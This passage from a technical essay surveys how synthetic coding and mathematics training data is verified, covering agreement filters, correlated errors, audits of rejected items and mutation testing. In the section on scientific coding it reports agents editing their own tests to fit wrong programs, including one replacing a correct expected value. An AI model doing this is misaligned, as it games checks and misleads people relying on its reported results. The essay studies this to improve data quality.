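Suppose the discount item has four solutions and four test suites. Three solutions wrongly discount an order of exactly 100, and three suites expect 90 for that order, while the fourth correctly expects 100. Each wrong solution passes three suites, so its quality is 0.75, and the correct solution's quality is 0.25. The suites that expect 90 each score 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and the correct suite scores −0.5. The rule therefore picks a wrong solution and a wrong suite, and the wide gap in scores makes the choice look safe. The scores would be the same if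 the three matching solutions and three matching suites were right.

If all the solutions and suites shared the misreading, every solution would pass every suite. The pipeline discards such items because they give it nothing to rank. This incidentally removes some unanimous mistakes, along with sound but easy items. Du and colleagues examined 25 of the discarded items and found that nearly all were very simple problems.

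People's main contribution to this pipeline is a set of 51 problems with human-written tests, which Du and colleagues use to evaluate the scoring rules. A rule succeeds on a problem if its top solution passes the human tests, and if its chosen suite and the human tests give the same results for the best and worst solutions. The initial rule succeeded on 48.2% of the problems, and the best later rule did more than 10 percentage points better. Some of the remaining failures are unavoidable, since no ranking can find a correct solution if all 16 are wrong. Because the search kept whichever rules did well on these few problems, the improvement might be smaller on new ones. Even so, testing the filter against human-written tests is a good idea that other developers could copy.

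### One model for nearly every part

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's technical report on the model of that name, describes a dataset with much weaker checks. The dataset contains algorithmic Python problems for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. In one variant, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and a Qwen3 model write problems from prompts as short as "Write a function", and then gpt-oss-120b rewrites the results to handle edge cases and adds unit tests. In the other, gpt-oss-120b writes the question and the answer, scores the answer for correctness, and corrects it if the score is bad. The report mentions no step that runs the code or the tests.

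In the second variant, an answer is kept because the model that wrote it also judges it correct. Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of judgment with DeepSeek-V3, which was more likely to accept its own solutions than those written by QwQ-32B. But it also identified many of its own failures on the hardest problems, so self-scoring has some value.

Errors probably matter less here than in a reinforcement learning dataset, because the tests don't determine any reward. The dataset also makes up only 0.2 billion of the 25 trillion pretraining tokens (the word fragments that models process). Adding it at the end of a smaller model's training improved scores on three coding benchmarks by one to two points. These gains show that the data is useful, but not how many of the answers are wrong.

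The human contribution varies widely among these pipelines:

| Pipeline | What has to agree | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| KodCode | a solution and expected outputs from the same model | any human-written material in its 12 sources |
| *rStar-Coder* | at least 60% of 16 solutions, or 40% for harder problems | 37,754 contest problems with solutions, used as seeds |
| Wu and colleagues | a vote on each input, then a reference solution that matches it well | 10,000 TACO code samples, from which GPT-4o extracted topics and techniques; an audit of 150 tasks |
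| Du and colleagues | 16 solutions and 16 test suites | 51 problems with tests |
| *Nemotron 3 Super*, second variant | an answer and its writer's own opinion of it | short prompts |

Human solutions seem to help a lot. *rStar-Coder* gets the expected outputs for its seed problems by running each problem's human solution. A model fine-tuned only on those problems scored 49.7% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 46.8% for one fine-tuned only on the synthetic problems, even though there were ten times as many synthetic problems. The seed problems may also be better written, so correct outputs may not explain the whole difference.

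### Why a higher pass rate can mean worse data

Suppose that one model writes solutions to 10,000 problems and another supplies the expected outputs, and that each is right 70% of the time. An item passes if both are right, or if both are wrong in the same way. The numbers below are illustrative, not measurements:

| Errors | Both right | Both wrong | Wrong in the same way | Items that pass | Share of these that are wrong |
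|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| independent; 5% of joint errors coincide | 4,900 | 900 | 45 | 4,945 | 0.9% |
| moderately correlated; 20% coincide | 5,500 | 1,500 | 300 | 5,800 | 5.2% |
| strongly correlated; 60% coincide | 6,000 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 7,200 | 16.7% |

Each model makes 3,000 mistakes in every row. The filter catches a mistake easily when only one of the two models makes it. As their mistakes overlap more, fewer items have exactly one wrong part, so more items pass. If p is the accuracy of each model, b the share of items on which both are wrong, and c the share of those on which their answers coincide, then

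$$\text{yield} = (2p - 1) + b(1 + c), \qquad \text{share wrong} = \frac{bc}{\text{yield}}$$

With p fixed, increasing b or c raises both the yield and the share of accepted items that are wrong.

The strongly correlated row is a pessimistic case. It implies a correlation of about 0.52 between the two models' errors, higher than the averages Gorbett and colleagues measured. The 60% figure matches the rate at which models coincided on HELM's multiple-choice questions. The moderate row, with a correlation of about 0.29, may be closer to what a developer gets from two model families.

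A developer sees the yield but not the errors. A yield of 72% could also come from two models that are each right 85% of the time and make independent errors. Then 7,236 items would pass, about 11 of them wrong. So at nearly the same yield, the share of accepted items that are wrong could be one in 640 or one in six. Running the filter again wouldn't help, since every accepted item would pass again.

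Yield is therefore a risky target, because a developer who tries several pairs of models and keeps the pair with the most passing items may choose the pair that shares the most mistakes. Wu and colleagues found that agreement and accuracy moved in opposite directions in a real pipeline. They compared test inputs that a model wrote directly with inputs from generator programs that the model wrote using a special library. Solutions agreed more on the directly written inputs, at 82.0% against 78.8%, but known-correct solutions passed only 77.4% of the resulting tests, compared with 87.9% for the generated inputs.

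### How often the code and its check share an error

Zhang and colleagues compared models' pass rates on their own tests with their pass rates on official tests, using 200 problems from the Japanese contest site AtCoder. When a model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, its pass rate was up to 40% higher than on the official tests. When the inputs were random and the outputs came from a correct solution, it was at most 5% higher. On some problems that a model never solved, its programs passed its own tests.

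Expected outputs that repeat the program's mistakes may not explain the whole difference, because the inputs differed too. A model that has to write out the answers may choose easy cases. In *rStar-Coder*, the inputs that GPT-4o wrote directly were mostly small, with sizes up to about 100 and none above 1,000, while the generator functions produced sizes up to 100,000. Easy inputs and matching mistakes both inflate the pass rate, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

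Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, looked directly for shared errors. They gave six models, working as agents, 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a method for calculating how structures deform and vibrate. The agents could run code and write their own checks before submitting. They submitted 926 programs, of which 249 failed an independent evaluation. In 71 of these failures (28.5%), the program and its check shared an assumption or error that the agent had never validated. For example, Kimi K3 misunderstood a material parameter and made the same mistake when calculating the expected results for its tests. The program passed those tests but failed four of the five independent checks.

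The 28.5% is a share of the failures and corresponds to about 8% of all 926 programs. Gaps in the checks were more common than shared errors, and many failures had several faults. In 73.1% of the failures, the agent had tested too few situations, and in 70.3% it had relied on general properties, such as the symmetry of a matrix, that a wrong program can also satisfy. In 12.0%, the agent had adjusted the test or its reading of the result to explain away a discrepancy. Kimi K3 once replaced a correct expected value with a calculation that matched its wrong program. The same can happen in any pipeline that lets an agent edit the tests until they agree with the solution.

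These percentages are approximate because language models assigned the categories. Three judge models chose exactly the same labels for only 104 of the 249 failures, and a fourth model decided the labels for the rest.

Hamdi and colleagues also found that a model that writes good programs doesn't necessarily write good tests. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct programs most often in a single attempt (87.1%), but only 49.9% of its tests both accepted the reference solution and rejected the faulty programs chosen for the comparison. GPT-6 Astra wrote correct programs slightly less often (82.4%), but 82.6% of its tests met both conditions. A developer should therefore choose a test writer by the quality of its tests.

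In another experiment, one of these two models wrote the programs and the other had to approve them. The tester had the specification and a compiled version of the program, but not the source code. With Astra writing and Fable testing, six of the 85 approved programs were wrong, or 7.1%, compared with 17.6% when Astra wrote programs alone in a single attempt. With the roles reversed, ten of 85 were wrong, or 11.8%, only slightly better than Fable's 12.9% alone. The pairs could also run and revise their code, so the separate tester may not account for all of the improvement. The experiment didn't include a trial in which a model tested its own family's programs under the same rules, so the benefit of using another developer's model remains unknown.

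### What the filter removes cheaply

Even a filter with strongly correlated errors is better than none. In the illustrative example, 30% of the solutions are wrong before filtering and 16.7% afterwards. Programs that crash, run forever or contain a one-off mistake rarely match an expected output. Zhang and colleagues found that models' own tests also caught some of the models' errors, despite the inflated pass rates.

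The benefit carries over to training. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 64,000 solutions with and without verification. It scored 53.4% on LiveCodeBench with the verified solutions and 47.0% with the unverified ones. Du and colleagues tested the effect of test selection by training models with reinforcement learning on the same 231 problems, using test suites chosen either by their rule or at random. All three models scored higher with the rule-selected suites, by 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points. Neither experiment included a version with trusted tests, so they don't show how much the remaining errors lowered the scores.

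The filter saves human time but takes a lot of computation. For 200,000 tasks, Wu and colleagues needed 1.6 million long solutions and 24 million program runs. Scoring 16 solutions against 16 test suites takes 256 runs for each problem. But nobody has to read the programs that crash or disagree, so a developer who has people available to check some items can have them check only those that passed.

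## Checking what the filter has thrown away

People who check only the items that passed can't tell how many sound ones the filter rejected. Solutions and tests agree less often on some kinds of problem than on others, so these losses change what a model learns from the dataset, whereas random losses would only waste computation.

### Why agreement falls

A hard problem usually takes more steps, and two attempts can diverge at any of them. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Simplify, Agree, Distill*, illustrate this with a problem of k steps. Suppose the model gets each step right with probability p, which is at least one half, and a difference at any step changes the final answer. Two attempts match at a step if both are right, which has probability p², or if both make the same mistake, which has probability at most (1 − p)². These add up to no more than p, so if the steps are independent,

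$$P(\text{two attempts agree}) \le p^k$$

With p = 0.95, two attempts agree at most 60% of the time on a ten-step problem and at most 21% on a thirty-step one. Low agreement is therefore normal on a long problem, even if nothing is wrong with it. Chen and colleagues note that the calculation leaves out correlated errors.

Attempts at an ambiguous problem can disagree even though each one follows the statement. A filter can't distinguish such a problem from a clear one that half of the attempts got wrong. It also misses the ambiguity if the model always chooses the same reading.

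Novelty could lower agreement in two ways. If a problem is unlike anything in the training data, the model has no standard method to use, so its attempts may vary more. An unusual solution to an ordinary problem can also fail tests written for the usual one, for instance because they call a helper function that only the usual solution has.

### Stricter filters lose harder problems

The evidence is strongest for hard items. Gureja and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 write problems, solutions and tests, then filtered them in different ways. For each filter, they fine-tuned Cohere's 7-billion-parameter Command model on 70,000 of the surviving items plus the same amount of public contest code. They trained each version with three random seeds and averaged its scores over six coding benchmarks.

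In one experiment, Gureja and colleagues required solutions to pass one, two, three or four tests. Requiring two tests instead of one raised the average score by 3 points, but requiring more than two lowered it again. The training sets were all the same size, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the drop. When a larger model, Command A, rated the difficulty of the surviving items, they found that each additional test disproportionately removed the harder ones.

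A difference in test error rates can produce this pattern. Suppose that 5% of the tests for easy problems are wrong, compared with 30% for hard problems, and that the errors are independent. A correct solution to an easy problem passes one test 95% of the time and four tests 81% of the time. For a hard problem, the figures are 70% and 24%. These error rates are invented, but whenever the rates differ, the ratio between the pass rates grows as tests are added.

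Another experiment compared two training sets of different difficulty. One had 40% hard and 20% easy items, the other had 20% hard and 40% easy, and the remaining 40% of each was medium. The model trained on the harder set scored 6 points higher on average. To find enough hard items, Gureja and colleagues accepted solutions that passed only 60% of their tests, so some of those solutions were probably wrong.

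These results come from one small model and cover only fine-tuning. The difficulty ratings come from a language model that saw each problem with its solution, so it may have rated long or complicated code as hard. The six points are a good reason to look for hard items among the rejections, but they don't show how many of the rejected items are sound.

In *FLAMES*, Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in mathematics. One model wrote 150,000 problems, another wrote three solutions to each, and they fine-tuned a third model on what different filters kept. Requiring all three answers to match kept 30% of the problems, and the resulting model averaged 69.7% on two benchmarks. Requiring two matching answers kept 60% and gave 72.0%. Keeping every problem, with its first solution, gave 73.0%. The best result, 73.7%, came from keeping every problem and using the majority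 answer where there was one.

When Seegmiller and colleagues cut all the training sets to 45,000 problems, the scores differed by less than a point. The strict filter's more reliable solutions didn't make up for the problems it removed. The researchers also had a model judge whether problems from MATH, a human-written benchmark, were solvable. It rejected 30%, mostly from the two hardest of the five levels.

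*SPARQ* (2025) found that the less often a model solved a synthetic problem, the less likely the problem and its answer were to be valid, although training on the harder problems still didn't hurt. The paper counted a problem and its answer as valid if Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the same answer, so some of the apparent decline in validity may reflect Gemini's failures on harder problems.

### What a vote loses and what it still lets in

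Chen and colleagues give figures for the trade-off in a voting filter. They had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, attempt 29,434 mathematics problems eight times each and compared its most common answer to each problem with the known answer. On 9,218 problems, at most six of the eight attempts agreed. For 28% of these problems, no answer appeared in at least half of the attempts, so there was no usable vote, and the vote was right on 69% of the rest. Across all 29,434 problems, 9% had no usable vote, and the vote was right on 87% of the rest.

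A developer who discarded all 9,218 low-agreement problems would avoid about 2,100 wrong answers but lose about 4,600 right ones, along with 2,600 problems that had no usable vote. The figures also imply that the vote was right on about 93% of the problems where at least seven attempts agreed. That leaves roughly 1,400 wrong answers among the problems that rank as safest under the filter.

In the same work, the model wrote easier problems related to the ones it was unsure about. A filter kept the problems that the model answered consistently, and Claude Opus 5 then checked both the kept and the rejected ones. Few studies have directly checked what a self-consistency filter rejects. A problem counted as sound if it was well-posed and the model's most common answer was correct. Of the rejected problems, 27% were sound, compared with 78% of those kept for training. The rejections contained about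 2,800 sound problems, next to about 10,400 that the filter kept, so they were worth sampling even though the filter was right more often than not.

### The rejected programs under human review

A code filter relies on tests that might be wrong, unlike a vote among answers. A human review by Gureja and colleagues suggests that wrong and incomplete tests make passing or failing the filter a much weaker sign of whether a solution is correct. The review covered 300 Python solutions, 200 that the model's tests had accepted and 100 that they had rejected. Junior programming experts judged the tests and wrote more, and two senior experts reviewed and extended their work.

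Only 21% of the model's test suites were both correct and complete, while 53.6% were correct but incomplete. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two sets of verdicts, with 0 meaning no more agreement than chance predicts and 1 meaning they always agree. It was 0.07 between the model's tests and the experts' tests, and 0.77 between the junior and senior experts.

Among the rejected programs, 49% passed the junior experts' tests. If the kappa of 0.07 refers to the same tests, about 57% of the accepted programs must have passed them too. In that case, an accepted program was hardly more likely to be right than a rejected one. Weak tests may have let some of the rejected programs pass, but they would have helped the accepted programs as well.

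These tests were the simplest in the study. The prompt for them showed the model only the problem and asked for at least three tests. A more demanding prompt asked for about eight tests aimed at edge cases and showed the model a candidate solution and the existing tests. Filtering with these richer tests raised the trained model's average score by 3 points. Asking for tests that at least one candidate solution would fail added another point. Showing the test writer a solution risks copying the solution's mistakes into the tests, but here the benefit was larger.

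### Relaxing the pass threshold

Gureja and colleagues also tried pass thresholds of 10%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the tests, again with training sets of equal size. Thresholds of 60% to 80% gave the best results for most programming languages.

Whether a lower pass threshold helps depends on the tests. On LBPP, a difficult benchmark, lowering the threshold to 70% raised the score by 1 point with the richer tests but lowered it by half a point with the simplest ones. A program that passes six of eight varied tests is more likely to be correct, or nearly so, than one that passes two of three weak tests, which is often wrong.

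Correctness still mattered. In another experiment, the researchers took 41,000 problems and trained one model on solutions that passed most of their tests and another on solutions that failed nearly all of them. The first model scored 3 points higher. So relaxed thresholds probably help because they recover good solutions that bad tests rejected, and because a nearly correct program for a hard problem is still a useful example.

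Judging solutions with a language model was another workable substitute for strict tests. Training a model on solutions that GPT-4.1-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged correct worked about as well as training it on solutions that passed the richer tests. Only about a third of the solutions that either model chose were also selected using the tests. A developer could use such disagreements to decide which rejected items to examine.

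Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) went further in *SERA* and ran no tests. A model changes a repository, describes the change, then tries to reproduce it from the description. The pipeline keeps the second attempt if it contains enough of the first patch's lines, for example half of them. At the scales Shen and colleagues tried, this gave training data as good as test-based filtering did. The same model writes both patches, so the overlap is poor evidence that either one is correct. But a model trained on the second attempt can still learn how to navigate and edit a repository.

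This doesn't justify loose tests in reinforcement learning. In fine-tuning, a partly wrong solution is one flawed example among thousands, but in RLVR a wrong test penalizes correct programs each time it runs.

### When an unsolved task is broken

Developers who use reinforcement learning often apply a pass-rate filter, which has a model attempt each problem several times and drops problems it always or never solves. A problem that the model never solves yields no reward, and the filter drops it whatever the cause. *Closing the Data Loop* (2026), for example, describes the mathematics problems it removed because a strong model couldn't solve them as over-difficult or ambiguous. The dataset shrank from 815,300 problems to 459,600, without any check of how many of the removed problems were difficult and how many were ambiguous.

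The choice of model affects what such a filter removes. Mistral's researchers explain in *Magistral* (2025) that their first model would have misclassified many difficult problems as unsolvable. They used it only for a first selection, trained a stronger model on that selection, and had the stronger model attempt every problem in the original collection 16 times. They then removed the easy problems, the unsolved ones, and those where most attempts agreed on an answer other than the official one, which left 38,000 of 501,000 problems.

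Using a stronger model doesn't fix a task whose tests reject correct answers. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the Qwen team, reports that unclear instructions or mismatched tests were far more common among tasks that no attempt had solved than among tasks with high solve rates. Some of the tests passed only if the answer reproduced a typo from the original code.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in detail for SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks from real GitHub repositories. An agent reads an issue (a bug report or change request) and must write a patch that passes hidden tests. People wrote the issue, the gold patch and the tests. SWE-Gym's developers had checked only that the tests failed on the original code and passed with the gold patch.

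The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read the tests and flag any check that might reject a correct patch. For each flagged check, agents wrote a patch that followed the issue but differed from the gold patch on the detail being checked, then ran the tests on it. A task counted as flawed only if its tests rejected such a patch and the model that wrote the patch rated it a reasonable reading of the issue. Of the 2,001 tasks judged this way, 1,091 (55%) were flawed. Both model families upheld 963 of these verdicts.

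Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, had attempted each task eight times. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those it never solved had tests that rejected correct fixes and that the researchers couldn't repair. Among tasks it solved at least once but not always, the figure was 20%. Counting only the verdicts that both model families upheld, the figures were 68% and 13%. The models that judged the tests hadn't seen how often Qwen3.5-9B solved each task.

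Two of the researchers also checked 45 of the flagged details without seeing the verdicts. They agreed that neither the issue nor the repository settled 33 of them, including all eight from tasks the model never solved but only 25 of the 37 from tasks it sometimes solved. The 20% may therefore be somewhat too high, but correcting it would still leave a clear contrast.

SWE-Gym's 74% doesn't apply directly to a dataset written entirely by models, but the same problem could occur there. People wrote SWE-Gym's tests after seeing the fix, and the tests often require details of that fix that aren't in the issue. A model that writes tests after its own solution could do the same.

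### Dropping unsolved tasks or auditing them

Zhang, Xu and colleagues then trained the same 9-billion-parameter model with GRPO on different sets of 512 tasks, using three random seeds for each. The original and audited sets had the same number of never-solved tasks and nearly the same average pass rate. A further set came from a pass-rate filter, which replaced the 77 never-solved tasks in the original set with others that the model sometimes solved. The scores are the share of attempts that solved held-out tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks of the same general kind:

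| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| none (the model before training) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| audited, with extra tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

The audited tasks gave scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on the two benchmarks than the original tasks did. Averaged over both benchmarks, every run on audited tasks gained more than any run on original tasks. The pass-rate filter gave no similar gain, though one bad run accounts for much of its poor result. Without that run, the filter would have beaten the original tasks on average, but not the audited ones.

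The filter failed because it removed the wrong errors. GRPO learns only from groups of answers that receive different rewards, and flawed tasks that the model never solved supplied 0.9% of those groups. Flawed tasks that it sometimes solved supplied 19.5%, and the filter kept them all. One of these tasks was to make the pandas library warn users about an outdated kind of input. The issue didn't give the wording, but the hidden test required the exact sentence from the real pandas code. In one group of eight attempts, every patch added a warning, but only two passed, and both had reproduced that sentence. Four others failed only because of their wording. Training therefore rewarded the model for knowing or guessing the original text.

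It is less clear whether repair is better than removal. The audited set contained only 42 tasks with repaired statements, so most of its advantage comes from removing and replacing flawed tasks. The never-solved tasks that remained were also more useful, because their tests could reward a correct patch. The experiment doesn't separate these effects, and it covers one model and one source of tasks.

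The Qwen team used a language-model judge to remove tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests before reinforcement learning. This improved results on SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench, while results on SWE-bench Verified stayed about the same.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also looked for wrong patches that passed. On the audited tasks, at least 26% of the distinct passing patches broke something that had worked before. The researchers turned examples of these failures into 493 new tests for 143 of the 512 tasks. The new tests caught about a quarter of the wrong patches in a sample from training. Rewards on those 143 tasks fell by about 13 points, but the model trained with the new tests was hardly any better at passing them than a model trained without them. Its held-out scores changed by −0.1 and +1.1 points, well within the variation between runs. The held-out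 benchmarks may also accept patches that break working code, so their scores might not show whether the model had stopped writing them.

*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,861 tasks from three collections and found that a plausible wrong patch earned full reward on 5,351 of them. Strengthening the tests lowered rewards in training but improved held-out performance. Zhang, Xu and colleagues note that this result comes from single runs. They also note that it covers 4,889 tasks with tests known to be loose, while their own new tests covered about a quarter of a small set. Stronger tests may well help, then, if they reach enough of the data.

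### Ambiguous items and novel ones

The best evidence about ambiguous items comes from repairing them. In one SWE-Gym task, the issue specified an error when a user tries to remove a permission that doesn't exist, but the hidden test also required a particular error message. The model failed all eight attempts, then succeeded in seven of eight after Zhang, Xu and colleagues added a sentence giving the message. Across 154 repaired tasks, the average number of successful attempts rose by 2.1 out of eight, while it didn't change on 92 unrepaired tasks that the researchers measured again, which shows that the missing information had caused many of the failures.

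Repair often fails. Only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed the checks, which rejected any that gave away the solution or left a flaw in place. Liu and colleagues rewrote the issue for 1,233 tasks whose tests required something the original issue didn't mention.

People wrote these issues, and there is less evidence about synthetic statements. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Claude judged 87% of the kept problems to be well-posed but only 37% of the rejected ones, so disagreement between attempts does seem to pick out badly posed problems. But the experiment used mathematics problems, and the only judge was another model.

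Some problem statements are clear but allow several correct outputs, such as a request for any shortest route. A test that compares outputs exactly will reject all but one of them. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes finding such cases by running known correct solutions against the tests. If too many fail, the problem doesn't suit exact comparison. A developer can then replace the expected output with a program that checks whether an answer is valid.

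There is hardly any direct evidence about novel items, because none of these experiments sorts rejected problems by how unusual they are. The closest results concern unusual solutions. One SWE-Gym test depended on a private method and a private flag that weren't in the issue, so a correct patch with a different internal design would fail it. Gureja and colleagues found that training on two or five different solutions to each problem worked better than training on one. Using tests from three models instead of one raised scores by 3 points in C++ and 1 in Java, made no real difference in JavaScript, and lowered them by 1 in Python. Variety seems useful, but nobody has shown how much of it a self-consistency filter removes. A developer could get a first idea by recording how similar each item is to the seed problems, then checking whether the filter rejects sound items more often when they are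 less similar.

### A procedure for rejected items

A pipeline should log every item it rejects, recording the problem statement, all the solutions and tests, the actual outputs, the test that failed, and the number of attempts that succeeded. Many pipelines save only the items they keep, so nobody can tell afterwards whether a wrong test or a wrong program caused a rejection.

The next step is to sample the rejections by difficulty. The share of successful attempts is a convenient measure of difficulty, but errors in the tests also affect it. A stronger model's success rate or a person's rating can help to separate the two. Sampling equally from each level gives enough hard items to study, but the overall estimate must then weight each level by its share of the rejections. Suppose a filter rejected 6,000 easy, 3,000 medium and 1,000 hard items, and samples of 100 from each level contain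 10, 30 and 50 sound ones. The estimated total is 600 + 900 + 500 = 2,000 sound items, or 20% of the rejections, whereas an unweighted average of the three samples would give 30%.

Reviewers of the sample should look for a cause that running code can confirm. As in the SWE-Gym audit, they can write a program that follows the statement but differs from the reference solution on the suspect detail, and run the tests on it. If the program fails, the tests depend on that detail. Running code can't settle whether the program is based on a reasonable interpretation of the statement, so that still needs judgment, preferably from a person or from more than one model family. The reviewers shouldn't see the pass rate, because they could take a low one as evidence that a task is broken.

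What they find determines what to do with the item:

| Finding | Treatment |
|---|---|
| the solution is wrong and the tests are right | find a solution that passes and keep the item |
| a test expects something the statement rules out | correct or remove the test, then run everything again |
| the tests demand something the statement leaves open | add the missing requirement, or stop testing it |
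| several outputs are correct | check whether the output is valid instead of comparing it with one answer |
| nobody can establish the right answer | set the item aside for a stronger model, or drop it |

A repaired item should go through the whole filter again, with fresh attempts at the new statement. A repair that names the function to change may also tell the solver where the bug is.

The pipeline in *Magistral* uses solutions to correct the tests for contest problems automatically. If no solution passes a test but enough of them agree, the pipeline replaces the expected output with their most common one. This repairs tests with simple errors, but if the solutions share a mistake, it replaces a correct expected output with a wrong one.

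Checking a sample of 300 items this way would cost around $400 or somewhat more, since the SWE-Gym audit cost at least $1.30 per task in model use. A single reading without running any code matched the final verdict on 91% of tasks when Claude did it and 95% when GPT did. A developer could use such readings to sort the rejections and run code only for the doubtful ones. The developer can then judge from the sample whether a kind of rejection is common enough to examine in full.

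### The discount item, if its wording is disputed

Suppose the filter has rejected the discount item because its program returns 100 for an order of exactly 100, but its test expects 90. One reviewer says the test is plainly wrong. Another says that shops often use "over 100" loosely, so the problem statement is ambiguous.

To find out which tests the dispute affects, the reviewers write two programs that differ only at exactly 100. Both pass the tests at 50 and 200, but one fails the test at 100. If the reviewers agree after discussion that the ordinary meaning is clear, they change the expected value to 100. The original program then passes, and the item returns to the dataset.

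If they still disagree, the best fix is to add "An order of exactly 100 gets no discount" to the problem statement. The shop is invented, so there is no owner to ask, and they could choose the opposite rule instead, as long as the statement, the solution and the test all follow the same one.

They could also relax the test suite by replacing the test at 100 with tests at 99 and 101. The suite would then accept both readings but still reject a program that starts the discount at 90 or 110. However, the item would no longer teach anything about the exact boundary.

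Lowering the pass threshold would be worse. The program that gives no discount at 100 passes two of the three original tests, so a threshold of 60% would accept it. The program that gives the discount passes all three, so both programs would enter the training data as answers to the same statement.

There is little reason to drop an item that one sentence can repair, but the dispute belongs in the log whether the item is repaired or dropped. If many rejections result from ambiguous words such as "over", "between" or "up to", changing the prompt that produces the statements will save more items than repairing them one at a time.

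## Measuring the tests with coverage and mutation

An item can still have weak tests after filtering and repair, as the discount item would if it were tested only at 50 and 200. Nobody can read every test suite in a large dataset, so developers measure automatically how thoroughly each suite checks a program. In a synthetic dataset, that program is the reference solution, which may be wrong.

### What would make a suite adequate

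In 1975 John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart worked out when passing a suite of tests would prove a program correct. Their conditions apply to the criterion, the rule a tester uses to choose the tests. A criterion is valid if, whenever the program contains an error, at least one suite that satisfies the criterion reveals it. It is reliable if the program either passes every suite that satisfies it or fails every one. If a criterion is both valid and reliable, passing one such suite proves the program correct, because a program with an error would fail them all.

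For the discount item, a criterion could require one order below 100 and one of 100 or more. A suite with orders of 50 and 100 satisfies this criterion, as does a suite with orders of 50 and 200. Assuming for now that the expected prices are right, only the first suite catches the boundary error, so the criterion isn't reliable.

A tester can't know whether a criterion is valid and reliable without knowing which errors the program could contain, so researchers settled for a weaker measure, adequacy. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) defines adequacy as the degree to which a test suite meets a set of goals, such as running every line of the program. Adequacy substitutes for fault detection, which nobody can measure directly because the number of undiscovered faults is unknown.

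### Coverage

The most common goals concern which parts of the program the tests run. Here is the wrong reference solution for the discount item:

```
def price(order):
    total = order
    if order >= 100:
        total = order * 0.9
    return total
```

Line coverage is the share of executable lines that the tests run, and branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that they reach. A single test at 200 runs all four lines of the function's body, so line coverage is 100%. But the condition is never false, so branch coverage is only 50%. Adding a test at 50 raises branch coverage to 100% too, although neither test tries the boundary. Coverage also doesn't depend on the expected results. A test at 100 gives the same coverage whether it expects 90, expects 100 or checks nothing.

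Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, examined how well coverage predicts fault detection in five large Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines. From each program's own tests, they drew 1,000 random suites of each size (3, 10, 30, 100 tests and so on), for a total of 31,000 across the five programs. They made thousands of faulty copies of each program and counted how many each suite detected.

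They found a moderate to high correlation between coverage and detection when they ignored suite size. But larger suites tend to have higher coverage, and among suites of the same size, the correlation was only low to moderate. Neither branch coverage nor a stricter measure that requires every combination of conditions within a decision did better than line coverage. A 2021 review under the same title on It Will Never Work in Theory, a site about software engineering research, concludes that most of the predictive value lies in the number of tests.

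Chen, Holmes and colleagues later argued that researchers shouldn't hold suite size fixed. Testers add tests to reach a goal, so size grows with coverage, and large suites with low coverage are rare in practice. They also discuss a study of 250 Java projects that compared whole suites instead of random samples. It found that line coverage correlated strongly with the detection of planted faults, and that adding suite size didn't improve the prediction.

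Either way, low coverage is a useful warning, because tests can't find a fault in code they never run. High coverage means much less, especially for short functions like this one, which two tests can cover completely.

### Planting faults on purpose

Mutation testing measures whether a suite notices changes in what the program does. It has five steps:

1. Run the suite on the original program. Every test has to pass.
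2. Make many copies of the program, each with one small change. Mutation operators are the rules for these changes, such as replacing + with −, "and" with "or", or < with ≤.
3. Run the suite on each copy, or mutant. If at least one test fails, the suite has killed the mutant. Otherwise the mutant survives.
4. Set aside the equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original.
5. Calculate the share of the remaining mutants that the suite killed:

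$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{killed mutants}}{\text{all mutants} - \text{equivalent mutants}}$$

Inozemtseva and Holmes give an example of an equivalent mutant. A loop counts up from zero in steps of one and stops when the counter equals 10. If a mutation changes "equals 10" to "is at least 10", the loop still stops at the same point, so no test can kill this mutant.

No algorithm can recognize every equivalent mutant, and checking survivors by hand is slow. Inozemtseva and Holmes treated a mutant as equivalent if the program's full test suite didn't kill it, which removed between 0.4% and 35% of the mutants. This overestimates the number of equivalent mutants, but it let them compare smaller suites with the full one. The method doesn't work for a dataset with only one suite per item, because every survivor would count as equivalent and every suite that killed anything would score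 100%.

Some researchers leave equivalent mutants in the denominator. If a suite kills 60 of 100 mutants and 20 of the survivors are equivalent, its score is 75% by the formula above but 60% with the equivalent mutants included. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

In 1978, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward set out the two assumptions behind mutation testing. The competent-programmer hypothesis is that programmers write programs that are close to correct and need only a few small changes. The coupling effect is that tests that catch simple faults will also catch most complex ones. Inozemtseva and Holmes cite studies that support the coupling effect, in which test suites that detected many single-line faults also detected many multi-line faults.

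The assumptions explain how mutation testing can help people find errors in their own code. If the correct program differs only slightly from the current one, it may be among the mutants. To kill it, the programmer has to find an input that gives different outputs in the two programs and decide which output is right. A programmer who goes back to the requirements to decide will discover the error. An automatic pipeline usually treats the reference solution's output as correct instead.

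### Mutants as substitutes for real faults

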